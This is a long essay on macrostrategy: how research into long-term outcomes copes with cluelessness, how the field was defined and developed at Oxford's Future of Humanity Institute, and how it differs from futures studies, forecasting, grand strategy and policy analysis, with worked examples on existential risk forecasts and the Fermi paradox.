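If missing considerations are the problem, an obvious response is to look for them, as Bostrom recommended. Vinding also favours doing research that refines people's estimates and building up resources that they can use flexibly later.

But research is itself an action with long-term effects. A study of how a technology could cause a disaster might teach somebody how to cause one, and better forecasts can help a reckless government as well as a careful one. DiGiovanni rejects the related plan of leaving the hard decisions to better-informed people in the future, arguing that we cannot control our influence on the future precisely enough.

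Suppose that publishing the donor's study from the earlier example, worth up to 45 units, also has side effects, and that the evidence allows their expected value to be anywhere from −60 to 60. The study is then worth between −15 and 105 units. It is worse than doing nothing on some admissible probabilities, so the maximality rule does not favour it. If the side effects could only be between −30 and 30, the study would be worth at least 15 units and the donor should pay for it.

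Research therefore escapes the argument only when people can show that its side effects are small compared with its benefits. This is plausible for a foundation that privately checks one grant before making it. It is much less plausible for a new academic field that aims to change what governments and philanthropists do, because its possible side effects grow with its influence. Mogensen notes that under the maximality rule, a person may sometimes even refuse free information.

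K. Kirdan, a commenter during the competition, asks in *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* why learning should fail here when it works in much the same way in so many other areas. That success elsewhere is a good reason to expect research to improve our beliefs. DiGiovanni agrees that much more evidence and better models might one day make some comparisons possible. But a person can be confident of learning something and still have no idea whether learning it will make the world better.

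dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, tried to get past such clashes of intuition by simulating clueless agents on a computer. An agent that explores first and then uses the best strategy it has found can do better than one that keeps to familiar ground, provided it has enough time. Nobody knows whether humanity has enough time. A programmer also has to decide in advance how much harm exploring can do, which is exactly what clueless people do not know.

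Another defence treats research as a wager. If the sceptical argument is correct, no option is better than any other on impartial grounds, so a researcher loses nothing. If it is wrong, the research might do a great deal of good. *A case for ignoring unawareness* (Crisford, 2026) describes this kind of pragmatic response and DiGiovanni's answer that people have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion. Given those reasons, the researcher does give something up, because they could have spent the same years caring for the sick. The wager also does not favour research in particular, since someone who bets that the sceptical argument is wrong should do whatever looks best on their present estimates, which may be to stop searching and act.

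## What macrostrategy is and the argument for making it a field

Bostrom and his colleagues chose to keep searching and came to call this work macrostrategy. Bostrom defines it by the link between what people do now and long-term outcomes for humanity. Sandberg describes it as investigating "which crucial considerations are shaping what is at stake" for humanity's future, and the Future of Humanity Institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* page uses almost the same wording.

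### What the definitions cover

These definitions cover different research. The question of how much of the universe humans could ever reach fits Sandberg's definition because the answer affects how much is at stake, even though nobody can change that answer. It fits Bostrom's only if it bears on what people should do now. Bostrom's definition also covers work that Sandberg's leaves out, such as calculating how long a nuclear waste store will stay sealed. That calculation connects a present action to a distant outcome, but the result is unlikely to overturn anyone's priorities.

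On his website, Bostrom now describes his aim as understanding our "macrostrategic situation", including how current choices relate to "ultimate values". This aim can include moral philosophy, which his shorter definition does not mention.

The EA Forum's *Macrostrategy* entry gives a definition close to Bostrom's, then narrows it with a list. Macrostrategists assess general hypotheses about history and technology, develop concepts such as existential risk, and analyse what future technologies could do. They work more abstractly than people who rank causes, so the list excludes both the waste store and a comparison of two pandemic charities.

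*Macrostrategy research*, a 2026 guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines the word most broadly, as a loose set of efforts to find new issues, rank known ones and work out what a good future would be. Its examples of past success include research on the welfare of wild animals. Wild animals are alive today, so Bostrom's definition would include this research only for its long-term effects. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that there is no agreed term for all this work and that it used to call the earlier examples "global priorities research", so the track record it describes belongs partly to a field with a different name.

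### When the word appeared

The work began before it was called macrostrategy. In October 2005 the institute's first website gave its aim as understanding and evaluating humanity's long-term prospects, but Sandberg says the term macrostrategy emerged only in the later years. It was in public use by 11 April 2016, when Bostrom gave a talk on macrostrategy at the Bank of England. The bank's *One Bank Flagship Seminar by Professor Nick Bostrom* (2016) summarises his subject as the difficulty of maximising the expected value of an action's long-term consequences, particularly for someone whose goals are partly altruistic and give all times equal weight.

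That year, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* listed macrostrategy as a core research area beside technical AI safety, AI strategy and biotechnology safety. The institute was then about halfway through its life, so "later years" is imprecise. The term remained in use after the institute closed. According to Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae*, he has worked since 2024 at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a non-profit he founded.

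### Two macrostrategic hypotheses

The technological completion conjecture, which supported several arguments on the nanotechnology ladder, is a typical macrostrategic claim. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009) limits it to "important basic capabilities", such as the ability to fly. The conjecture does not predict that people will develop every possible flying machine or use every capability they obtain.

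The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* entry drops this limit and includes every technological capability that the laws of physics allow. That version is much easier to doubt, because physics presumably allows a machine that folds napkins into the shape of a cathedral, and quite possibly nobody will ever bother to build one.

Bostrom reasons that the short-term path of research makes little difference in the end. If funders neglect some capability, people may reach it by an indirect route, or general progress may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort, or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere.

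A worldwide ban that lasted for ever could have that second result. Using the conjecture to argue that bans are futile would therefore be circular, since anyone who thinks a ban could last for ever already has a reason to reject the conjecture. Evidence is also hard to find, because a capability that people still lack after a thousand years might arrive later. Bostrom suggests that readers who find the conjecture plausible but not strictly true could look for exceptions.

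If the conjecture is roughly right, the reasoning about timing and order on the nanotechnology ladder applies to every dangerous technology. The conjecture therefore belongs to macrostrategy rather than to the study of any single invention.

The hinge of history hypothesis, the claim that we live at an unusually influential time, is just as general. If it is true, altruists have a strong reason to spend their money now, whereas better opportunities in a later century would give them a reason to save it. The hypothesis is disputed, but a donor has to take some view of it before choosing how much to give this year.

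### The argument for a separate field

Bostrom, Sandberg and 80,000 Hours give various reasons for this kind of research, which fit together into an argument with five premises:

1. Long-term outcomes matter greatly.
2. Present actions can affect them in ways that people can partly foresee.
3. Important considerations about those effects remain undiscovered.
4. Existing disciplines do not look for them.
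5. A dedicated group can find them and influence decisions.

The argument needs all five. If each has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all are true is

0.8⁵ = 0.33, or about one in three.

Those odds could still justify a trial, because research costs little compared with what may be at stake. James Martin's grants to the institute totalled £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012.

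The institute did not take all five premises for granted. Sandberg writes that it assumed people could study long-term outcomes with some rigour and learn things that would help with decisions. He says that investigating how far these assumptions were true and useful was a major long-term focus. The institute had an interest in finding its own subject worth studying, but some of its results counted against the assumptions.

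### Long-term outcomes matter greatly

The moral case for this premise is the case for longtermism. Bostrom's 2003 paper about settling space argued from utilitarianism, but *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) outlines an argument that any plausible non-consequentialist theory leads to a similar conclusion.

The 2003 paper, which Sandberg calls foundational, shows how much difference a long view can make. Space contains enormous resources, so a utilitarian seems to have a strong reason to settle it as fast as possible. But a delay costs little on that timescale, whereas extinction costs everything. Suppose, with invented figures, that people could live good lives in space for a billion years, and that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving to settle it. Settling at once gives an expected

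0.80 × 1,000 million = 800 million good years.

Waiting a million years shortens that future slightly. If the extra care raises the chance of survival to 81%, the result is

0.81 × 999 million = 809 million good years.

The utilitarian should therefore care more about arriving safely than about arriving soon.

People who think they owe far more to those alive today than to future generations will not be persuaded by such calculations. But the premise only has to justify a small field. A government that gave the far future a hundredth of the weight it gave the present could still think it worth paying a few dozen people to study it.

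### Present actions have partly foreseeable effects

In a paper on nanotechnology, Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz argued that to plan for the future, societies need knowledge, an ability to learn, attention to the present, and resilient institutions, rather than prediction. Bostrom replies that all of these depend on prediction, because lessons from the past help only if they will still apply, and somebody has to predict which institutions will prove resilient.

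He adds that the distant future is not always harder to predict than the near future. It may be hard to say where a traveller will be one hour into her journey, but easy to say that she will have arrived after five hours. Ruling out even one scenario also counts as a degree of prediction.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall did something like this when they used evidence from the distant past to put an upper limit on the natural risk of human extinction. A simplified version of the reasoning goes as follows. Humans have existed for roughly 200,000 years. If natural hazards had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping them out each year, the chance of surviving that long would be

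(1 − 1/10,000)^200,000 ≈ e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion.

The natural risk is therefore almost certainly much lower than that. Only survivors can look back at such a record, so it may make the past seem safer than it was. The researchers drew on earlier work about this bias. Sandberg considers the result a strong case that risks from human activity are higher than natural ones, which helps people choose which risks to work on.

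The institute's surveys of AI experts found little consensus about when advanced AI would arrive, and Sandberg sees good reason to doubt that such forecasts are accurate.

The example of the traveller also reveals a weakness in the premise, because the most foreseeable parts of the future may be the ones that people can least affect. Her destination is predictable because small choices along the way don't change it. Humanity's eventual capabilities are likewise foreseeable under the completion conjecture because it assumes that today's funding decisions don't affect them. People can influence the order in which technologies arrive and how they are used, but Bostrom concedes that the factors behind a technology's uses and effects are often hard to predict.

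Extinction is the clearest exception, because people alive today could cause or prevent it and its long-term result is easy to foresee. So the premise is more secure for research on extinction than for research on, say, the values of a distant civilisation. Someone who accepts the argument for cluelessness would reject even this exception, because preventing extinction has other effects that nobody can weigh.

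### Important considerations remain undiscovered

Bostrom compares people to ants that carry needles without knowing why, or whether doing so will turn out to be good. The main evidence that important considerations are still missing is that people noticed others only recently. 80,000 Hours gives as an example the idea that AI systems might be conscious or deserve moral consideration. Researchers such as Carl Shulman and Bostrom pioneered it while looking for neglected issues of enormous scale, and the AI company Anthropic now has AI welfare on its agenda.

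However, past discoveries don't show how many crucial considerations are left. Early researchers may have found the largest ones first, and some of the rest may be impossible to find.

This premise is also in tension with the one about foresight. If a great many important considerations are missing, people's present foresight is worth little, but if hardly any are missing, a new field has little to find. The two premises are therefore less likely to be true together than separately chosen probabilities suggest, so the one-in-three estimate is probably too high. Both can still be true if the truth lies somewhere in the middle, as Bostrom thinks it does. In his view, we have some idea of what will happen but are well short of knowing exactly.

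### Existing disciplines do not look for them

Religions have long taught about humanity's ultimate destiny, philosophers such as Hegel and Marx wrote about where history was heading, and novelists have set stories in the future. But Bostrom argues that people rarely treat humanity's future as a subject on which it is important to have factually correct beliefs.

The same essay lists climate change, nuclear waste, biodiversity and population policy as areas with long time horizons. Each already has its own experts, so one could object that a new field is unnecessary. Bostrom answers that arguments in these areas often rely on unstated assumptions about humanity's future, which somebody should examine. A crucial consideration may also combine findings from several fields. Sandberg recalls that job applicants at the institute often seemed too focused on narrow topics and uninterested in linking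 their research with other people's. Futures studies and forecasting are closer rivals to macrostrategy than any of these specialist fields.

Another possibility is that scholars neglect these questions because they can't answer them. Sandberg replies that many of the institute's topics once attracted sneers but became respectable some years later. Fashion can explain some of the neglect, though a history of the institute naturally gives more space to topics that succeeded than to those that failed.

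If the questions are answerable, their neglect makes research on them a better use of money. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015) records Bostrom's view that research with near-term relevance will probably find funding anyway, while research on more peculiar problems will not. He thought that adding 100 talented people to AI safety and another 100 to AI development would reduce existential risk on balance. If, hypothetically, AI safety had 100 people and AI development had 10,000, this would double the first field and enlarge the second by only 1%. 80,000 Hours estimates that still only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI.

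### A dedicated group can find them and influence decisions

In its 2016 review, the Future of Humanity Institute reported that its staff had worked out "top funding ideas" for improving the long-term future and presented them to a large foundation, some major donors and a government agency. It said that some of these ideas had been adopted, but did not say which ones or whether they had worked.

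The review documents another case better. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the institute, gave evidence to a British parliamentary committee. The committee's report referred to it and recommended a standing commission on artificial intelligence. In January 2017 the government announced that it intended to create one. This is evidence that the institute had influence, but the institute classed such work as AI strategy, which it listed separately from macrostrategy.

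80,000 Hours concedes that macrostrategists may find it harder to influence decisions than researchers who work on policy or inside AI companies, because their topics are abstract and often suggest no immediate action. But it argues that they can instead reach the grantmakers and non-profit founders whose priorities eventually influence decision makers.

It might also be better to wait, since future researchers will know more about AI and may have AI tools that make the work easier. 80,000 Hours answers that nobody knows how long people have to act on each issue. It also thinks relying on AI to automate macrostrategy soon would be unwise, because AI's abilities develop unevenly. It recommends that a few people look further ahead while most work on risks that are already appearing.

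Influence can also do harm. In 1968, Paul Ehrlich warned of imminent global famine in his book *The Population Bomb*. Several governments then acted to limit population growth. Many Indian states made sterilisation a condition of getting water, electricity, ration cards or medical care, and China later introduced its one-child policy. 80,000 Hours calls the fears wildly overblown and the measures unnecessary and often very harmful. The fifth premise must therefore include the claim that the group's conclusions will usually be right, but macrostrategists can rarely check a conclusion before somebody acts on it.

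## How macrostrategy differs from futures studies, forecasting, grand strategy and policy analysis

Governments already employ people to think about the future, though hardly any of them would call themselves macrostrategists. Futures studies, forecasting, grand strategy and policy analysis are the four older practices that overlap most with macrostrategy. If people in one of these fields already look for crucial considerations, the fourth premise of the argument for a separate field is false.

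To compare these fields, suppose a finance minister asks whether to double public spending on AI research so that more powerful systems arrive sooner.

### Futures studies

In *Foundations of Futures Studies Volume 1*, the sociologist Wendell Bell (2003) presents futures studies as systematic and explicit thinking about alternative futures, meant to make the possibilities better known and to increase people's control over what happens. In *Futures Studies*, Inayatullah (2013) defines the field as the study of possible, probable and preferable futures, including the worldviews and myths behind each. Inayatullah writes that over about fifty years, its practitioners moved from predicting the future to mapping alternatives, and then to shaping the futures people want.

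Futures studies typically produces scenarios, which describe different ways the future could turn out, and Delphi studies. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for one prominent expert to sway the others.

A futurist might write four scenarios for the minister by combining fast or slow AI progress with ownership by a few companies or by many. The minister would learn which spending plans look tolerable in all four, and perhaps which scenario citizens prefer, but would not get a yes-or-no answer.

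Bostrom complains that people rarely try to have factually correct beliefs about humanity's future. This criticism applies more to the study of myths than to Bell. A book review in Actuarial Futures (1998) explains Bell's position, critical realism, which holds that a belief about the future can be reasonable even if it later turns out to be false. Bostrom takes much the same view when he argues that some probabilities for future events are easier to defend than others.

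### Forecasting

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly regarded analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Their disagreement made it unclear what their expertise was worth, and Tetlock went on to measure it.

Forecasters give probabilities for events that will clearly either happen or not happen by a certain date, so anyone can score them afterwards. A common measure is the Brier score,

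(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely, and says so, expects a score of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

If they exaggerate and say 90%, their expected score is worse, at 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, so the rule rewards honesty.

*Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes how Tetlock and Barbara Mellers used such scores in a four-year tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, organised from 2011. They picked the most accurate 2% of their volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, and put them in teams, which did better than the intelligence analysts.

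A forecaster might tell the minister that an AI system has a 60% chance of passing a certain test by 2029 with the extra money and a 50% chance without it. These forecasts don't help the minister decide whether passing the test would be good. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) adds that tournament questions have to be narrow and well defined, so they leave out much of the messiness of real situations.

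### Grand strategy and policy analysis

Grand strategy is how a state matches its ends to its means. The British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart described it as directing all of a nation's resources, including its economy and diplomacy, towards the political aim of a war, and planning for the peace that follows. The historian John Lewis Gaddis applies the idea more widely, to any attempt to fit potentially unlimited aspirations to capabilities that are always limited. Grand strategy typically produces a doctrine, such as containment, that guides many separate decisions. Containment was the American policy of limiting Soviet expansion without fighting the Soviet Union directly.

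A grand strategist would want to know how close the minister's rivals are and what else the money could buy, such as ships. Harm to foreigners would matter mainly if it affected the state's own aims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doubling the budget gains the minister's country 50 units but adds a risk of worldwide disaster with an expected harm of 200 units, 10 of which would fall on the country. The plan is worth 50 − 10 = 40 units to the state and 50 − 200 = −150 units to the world.

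A policy analyst compares options for a client by stated criteria and usually ends with a recommendation. The minister's options might be to double the budget, leave it alone, double it on condition that laboratories pass safety tests, or help hospitals use existing AI. The analyst would estimate how each option affects costs, growth, jobs and security, and might find that helping hospitals offers the best value. Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder includes no arguments about what else the money could buy.

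### The macrostrategist's answer

A macrostrategist would first ask whether getting powerful AI sooner would be good for humanity, including future generations. The answer might depend on whether people would have time to make it safe, and on which other dangerous technologies would come after it.

The Future of Humanity Institute also contributed a more general argument, the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that ten governments could each launch a harmful project alone, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

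1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, or 65%.

The minister should therefore be suspicious if other governments with similar evidence have held back. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, who work on strategy for reducing existential risk, note that the institute classed this argument as macrostrategy. They regard it as a strategic consideration that bears on several existential risks, but doubt that it is a crucial consideration.

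The five practices typically differ as follows.

| Practice | Time horizon | Client | Standard of success | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures studies | Decades | A public body, company or community | People see more possible futures and choose better among them | Participants' reactions and later plans |
| Forecasting | Months to a few years | Anyone with a question that will resolve | Probabilities close to what happens | A score for each resolved question |
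| Grand strategy | Years to decades | A state's leaders | The state achieves its ends with the means it has | Rivals' responses, often with disputed causes |
| Policy analysis | A budget period to decades | The official who asked for advice | The chosen option does well by the stated criteria | Pilot schemes and later evaluations |
| Macrostrategy | Centuries or longer | Humanity, though donors and governments use the results | Better expected long-term outcomes | Mostly criticism from other researchers |

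### Policy analysis over a century

The time horizons in the table are only typical. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) offered a quantitative method for long-term policy analysis two years before Bostrom's institute opened. They worked at RAND, and a donor, Frederick S. Pardee, paid for the research. They thought that a record of bad predictions, such as the claim that humans would never fly, had discouraged policymakers from looking more than a few months or years ahead.

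Lempert and colleagues' solution was to ask how people can choose actions today that are consistent with their long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. The analyst tests near-term strategies against many modelled futures, as in RAND's work on climate policy, and often prefers those that people can adjust as they learn. The minister, for example, might raise the budget in stages and stop if safety research falls behind.

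This question is very close to Bostrom's definition of macrostrategy, so he was not the only one linking present actions to outcomes a century away. As their example, Lempert and colleagues chose sustainable development, a goal that many governments had already accepted. A macrostrategist would also ask whether some neglected argument makes a different goal more important. But an analyst using the RAND method could add such an argument to the model once somebody had thought of it.

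### Bostrom and Tetlock on distant predictions

Bostrom denies that predictability has to fall with distance in time, and suggests that the very distant future may be a subject for natural science, particularly cosmology. By contrast, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in the Future of Humanity Institute report *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, expect accuracy to decline as forecasts reach further ahead, though not all the way to chance.

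The forecaster and the macrostrategist can both be right because they are considering different time spans. Suppose an invention has a 2% chance of arriving each year until it arrives. The chance that it exists after *n* years is 1 − 0.98^*n*, which is 18% after 10 years, about 50% after 34 years and 99.8% after 300 years. A forecaster can be fairly confident that the invention won't arrive in the next decade, and a macrostrategist can be almost certain that it will exist in 300 years. Both are most uncertain about the decades in between, when the minister's decision would make the most difference. The macrostrategist's confidence assumes that the yearly chance never drops to zero, and the technological completion conjecture makes a similar assumption.

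Bostrom also uses a method that Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses established physical laws and computer simulations to work out what a machine could do if somebody built it. Forecasters rarely do this. The results can help a minister understand what is at stake, but not when a technology will arrive or whether the government should pay for it.

### The institute's own forecasting

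Some of the institute's work was forecasting or close to it. In a 2008 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom, participants put the chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 5%. The institute surveyed people about machine intelligence in 2011, and Vincent Müller and Bostrom later asked experts about future progress in AI. In Katja Grace's 2017 survey of AI experts, respondents expected human-level AI within a few decades and gave a non-trivial probability to extremely bad outcomes. Later surveys have mostly found shorter timelines. Sandberg credits the institute with pioneering the systematic use of such surveys, and thinks they are a useful record of what the field believes even if the forecasts are poor. The surveys' method resembles that of a one-round Delphi study.

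The 2022 report blurs the boundary further, although none of its three authors worked at the institute. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for existential risk, because forecasters would have to wait decades for their scores. They propose reciprocal scoring, in which separate teams of accurate forecasters predict each other's median answer. A team can then learn within days how well it predicted another team's 25-year forecast. But the teams may agree only because they share a misconception.

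Karger and colleagues also want to find the short-term events that would most change people's minds about a long-term risk. They propose an "evidence ratio" for comparing such events. If X is the disaster and A is the event, the ratio is roughly

|mean of P(X | A) − mean of P(X | not A)| ÷ average spread of the forecasts.

Suppose forecasters put the risk at 12% on average if A happens and 4% if it doesn't. The spread (standard deviation) of their forecasts is 3 percentage points in the first case and 1 in the second. The averages differ by 8 points and the mean spread is 2, so the ratio is 4. If A were the result of a baseball final, the ratio would be close to zero.

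An event with a high ratio resembles a crucial consideration that people can watch for, so macrostrategists can use the method to rank some of their ideas before the long-term outcome is known. The method works only for ideas that have been turned into clear questions. Many steps on Bostrom's ladders are hard to state that way, such as the claim that preparation will not start until a large project does.

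The last part of the proposal is almost policy analysis. Teams estimate how much a policy would reduce a risk if a government adopted it immediately, then divide that reduction by the policy's cost. Nobody can score these estimates directly, because it is impossible to observe the same world both with and without the policy.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters tried several of these ideas in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, recruited 169 people. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts, mostly on particular risks. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then joined mixed teams in which superforecasters and experts tried to persuade each other. The organisers awarded prizes for good explanations as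 well as accuracy, and used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about dates after 2030.

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in population below 5,000. The median forecasts for 2100 come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and, for AI, from a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

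| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The gap on AI is large enough to reverse the advice to the minister. Suppose that doubling the budget brings benefits worth 100 units, that it raises the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth of its present level, and that extinction would cost 100,000 units. With the superforecasters' figure, the plan is worth

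100 − 0.00038 × 100,000 = 62.

With the experts' figure, it is worth

100 − 0.003 × 100,000 = −200.

Only the two forecasts in this example are real, but *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament in a similar way to weigh the benefits of science against the danger of biological catastrophes. It treats these forecasts as the best available estimates of that danger, though it acknowledges that the two groups disagree substantially.

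The gap hardly mattered for other decisions. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Unlike the minister, a donor choosing which risk to work on could therefore leave the disagreement unresolved.

Four months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on distant questions where they had little fear of an embarrassing score. People most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long term. The sample may also have widened the gap between experts and superforecasters, since 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Very small probabilities are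 also hard to measure. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude.

### Scores so far

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The average individual in either group did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Both groups were too pessimistic about AI progress and too optimistic about climate technology. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

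Across all the resolved questions, accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so the minister cannot use the experts' better short-term record on AI to choose between the 0.38% and 3% estimates of extinction risk.

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public had expected much too little progress, AI experts somewhat too little, and company leaders slightly too much. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

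Forecasters did better on some other questions. Most correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now. Epoch AI's survey *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also found that the median forecast for that one year was close on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best system scored 40.7%. Even so, a minister who had relied on the usual experts in 2024 would have expected far more time to prepare than there was.

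AI may now make forecasts cheaper and more plentiful. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no statistically significant difference between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems in a contest that summer. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, about what will happen if something else does, as an unsolved challenge for these systems. The minister's question is conditional, as are nearly all questions in macrostrategy.

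### Which differences are real

Macrostrategy shares its long time horizon and concern for factual accuracy with other fields, and the institute differed from them on these points mainly in emphasis. RAND's analysts were already planning a century ahead, though the institute looked much further into the future. Forecasters take accuracy more seriously than anyone because they publish their scores.

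Macrostrategy differs from grand strategy and most policy analysis in whose interests it counts. Advising a state to accept a loss for the sake of humanity would not be grand strategy. The difference from futures studies is less clear here, because futurists also discuss what future people should want. Macrostrategists are more likely to estimate roughly how much is at stake. Sandberg argues that if one factor is many orders of magnitude larger than another, a conclusion can hold despite a lot of uncertainty about both. However, this works only if the sign of the larger factor is known.

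Bostrom's strongest candidate for a new idea is the deliberate search for arguments that overturn a goal. Good policy analysts sometimes do this too, by telling clients they have asked the wrong question. But a minister who wants advice on an AI budget is unlikely to pay for a study of whether technological progress is good. If one did, and told the analyst to consider everyone who will ever live, the analyst would be doing macrostrategy.

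## The macrostrategy research group in Oxford, 2014–2024

The macrostrategy research group at the Future of Humanity Institute listed its subjects as future technologies (including superintelligent AI), existential risk assessment, anthropics, population ethics, the ethics of human enhancement, game theory and the Fermi paradox. Anthropics studies how to correct for the fact that evidence exists only where somebody has survived to observe it. Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people live, and game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens in such a large universe.

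These seemingly unrelated subjects each bear on how much is at stake in the long-term future or on how likely humanity is to reach it. The same few people worked on several of them, so the group had no sharp boundary with the rest of the institute. Besides Bostrom and Sandberg, they included Toby Ord and Eric Drexler, who joined in 2011. Stuart Armstrong worked mainly on AI safety but also wrote about how civilisations might spread through space. Two outside associates, Robin Hanson and Milan Ćirković, contributed to the work on aliens.

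### Growth after *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, and much more money followed. From 2005 to 2016, the institute received 60% of its funding from the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin's gift had created, 20% from private donors, and 20% from Amlin, a reinsurance company that wanted to know whether insurers could all fail together because they relied on the same catastrophe models. In 2015 the institute's researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. The European Research Council also awarded €2 million for a project on decisions under radical uncertainty.

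Open Philanthropy then became the largest funder. It gave £1.6 million in 2017 and promised up to £13.3 million in 2018, the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), £6 million of this was committed up front, and further funds were for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy's grant record, *Future of Humanity Institute*, lists macrostrategy as one purpose of the money, but the largest parts were for a training programme, biosecurity and AI governance. The institute could therefore grow quickly without its macrostrategy group growing as fast.

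Owen Cotton-Barratt led the institute's training programme, the Research Scholars Programme, from 2018. It gave young researchers two years to learn and to work across disciplines. A separate scheme funded doctoral students. Just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors.

### How the researchers worked

Most of the institute's meetings were for discussing ideas, often informally, and very few were for planning. Ough describes a central room ringed with whiteboards, where staff sketched anything from AI safety solutions to the course of an interstellar war. Researchers did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in journals.

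In return, they had little job security. Contracts lasted two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that the institute offered extensions to about 30% of its hires. He thinks short contracts let it take chances on unusual candidates, because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone.

Many projects started from what physics allows. The institute used the term "exploratory engineering" for Drexler's method of working out what an unbuilt machine could do. The method gives only a lower bound on what future technology can achieve, because people may discover better designs.

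The researchers also liked using rough models to settle questions without precise numbers. One of their rules was that finding the best action can be worth up to half the difference in value between the best and second-best. Suppose a donor has two options worth 100 and 10 and no idea which is which. Choosing at random gives an average of 55, while knowing the answer gives 100. The knowledge is therefore worth 45, half the difference of 90 between the options. If a few actions matter far more than the rest, as the institute believed, research into priorities is worth a lot. The rule assumes that the research can identify the better option.

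Once a topic was established, the institute tried to hand it on. Its AI governance team started in 2017, grew into its largest team, and left the university in 2021 to become the Centre for the Governance of AI. This practice helped create new fields, but it also tended to leave the institute with the topics whose methods were least settled.

### Dissolving the Fermi paradox

Discussions of the Fermi paradox often use the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy as

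*N* = *R*∗ × *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*_c × *L*.

*R*∗ is the number of stars that form each year, *f*ₚ is the fraction of those stars with planets, and *n*ₑ is the number of habitable planets per star with planets. The next three terms are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that others could detect. *L* is how many years a detectable civilisation lasts.

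Most people who use the equation put in one best guess for each term. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that this creates the paradox, because it treats guesses as certainties. They show how with a toy example. Suppose that nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a star, and that each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the chance per star is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is

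(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹¹) ≈ e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

An empty galaxy would be astonishing if each factor had a single fixed value. When a computer instead draws each factor at random from its whole range, many times over, the galaxy is empty in 21.45% of cases. The average is still 100 civilisations, but it now combines some very crowded galaxies with many nearly empty ones, because a few low factors are enough to make the product tiny.

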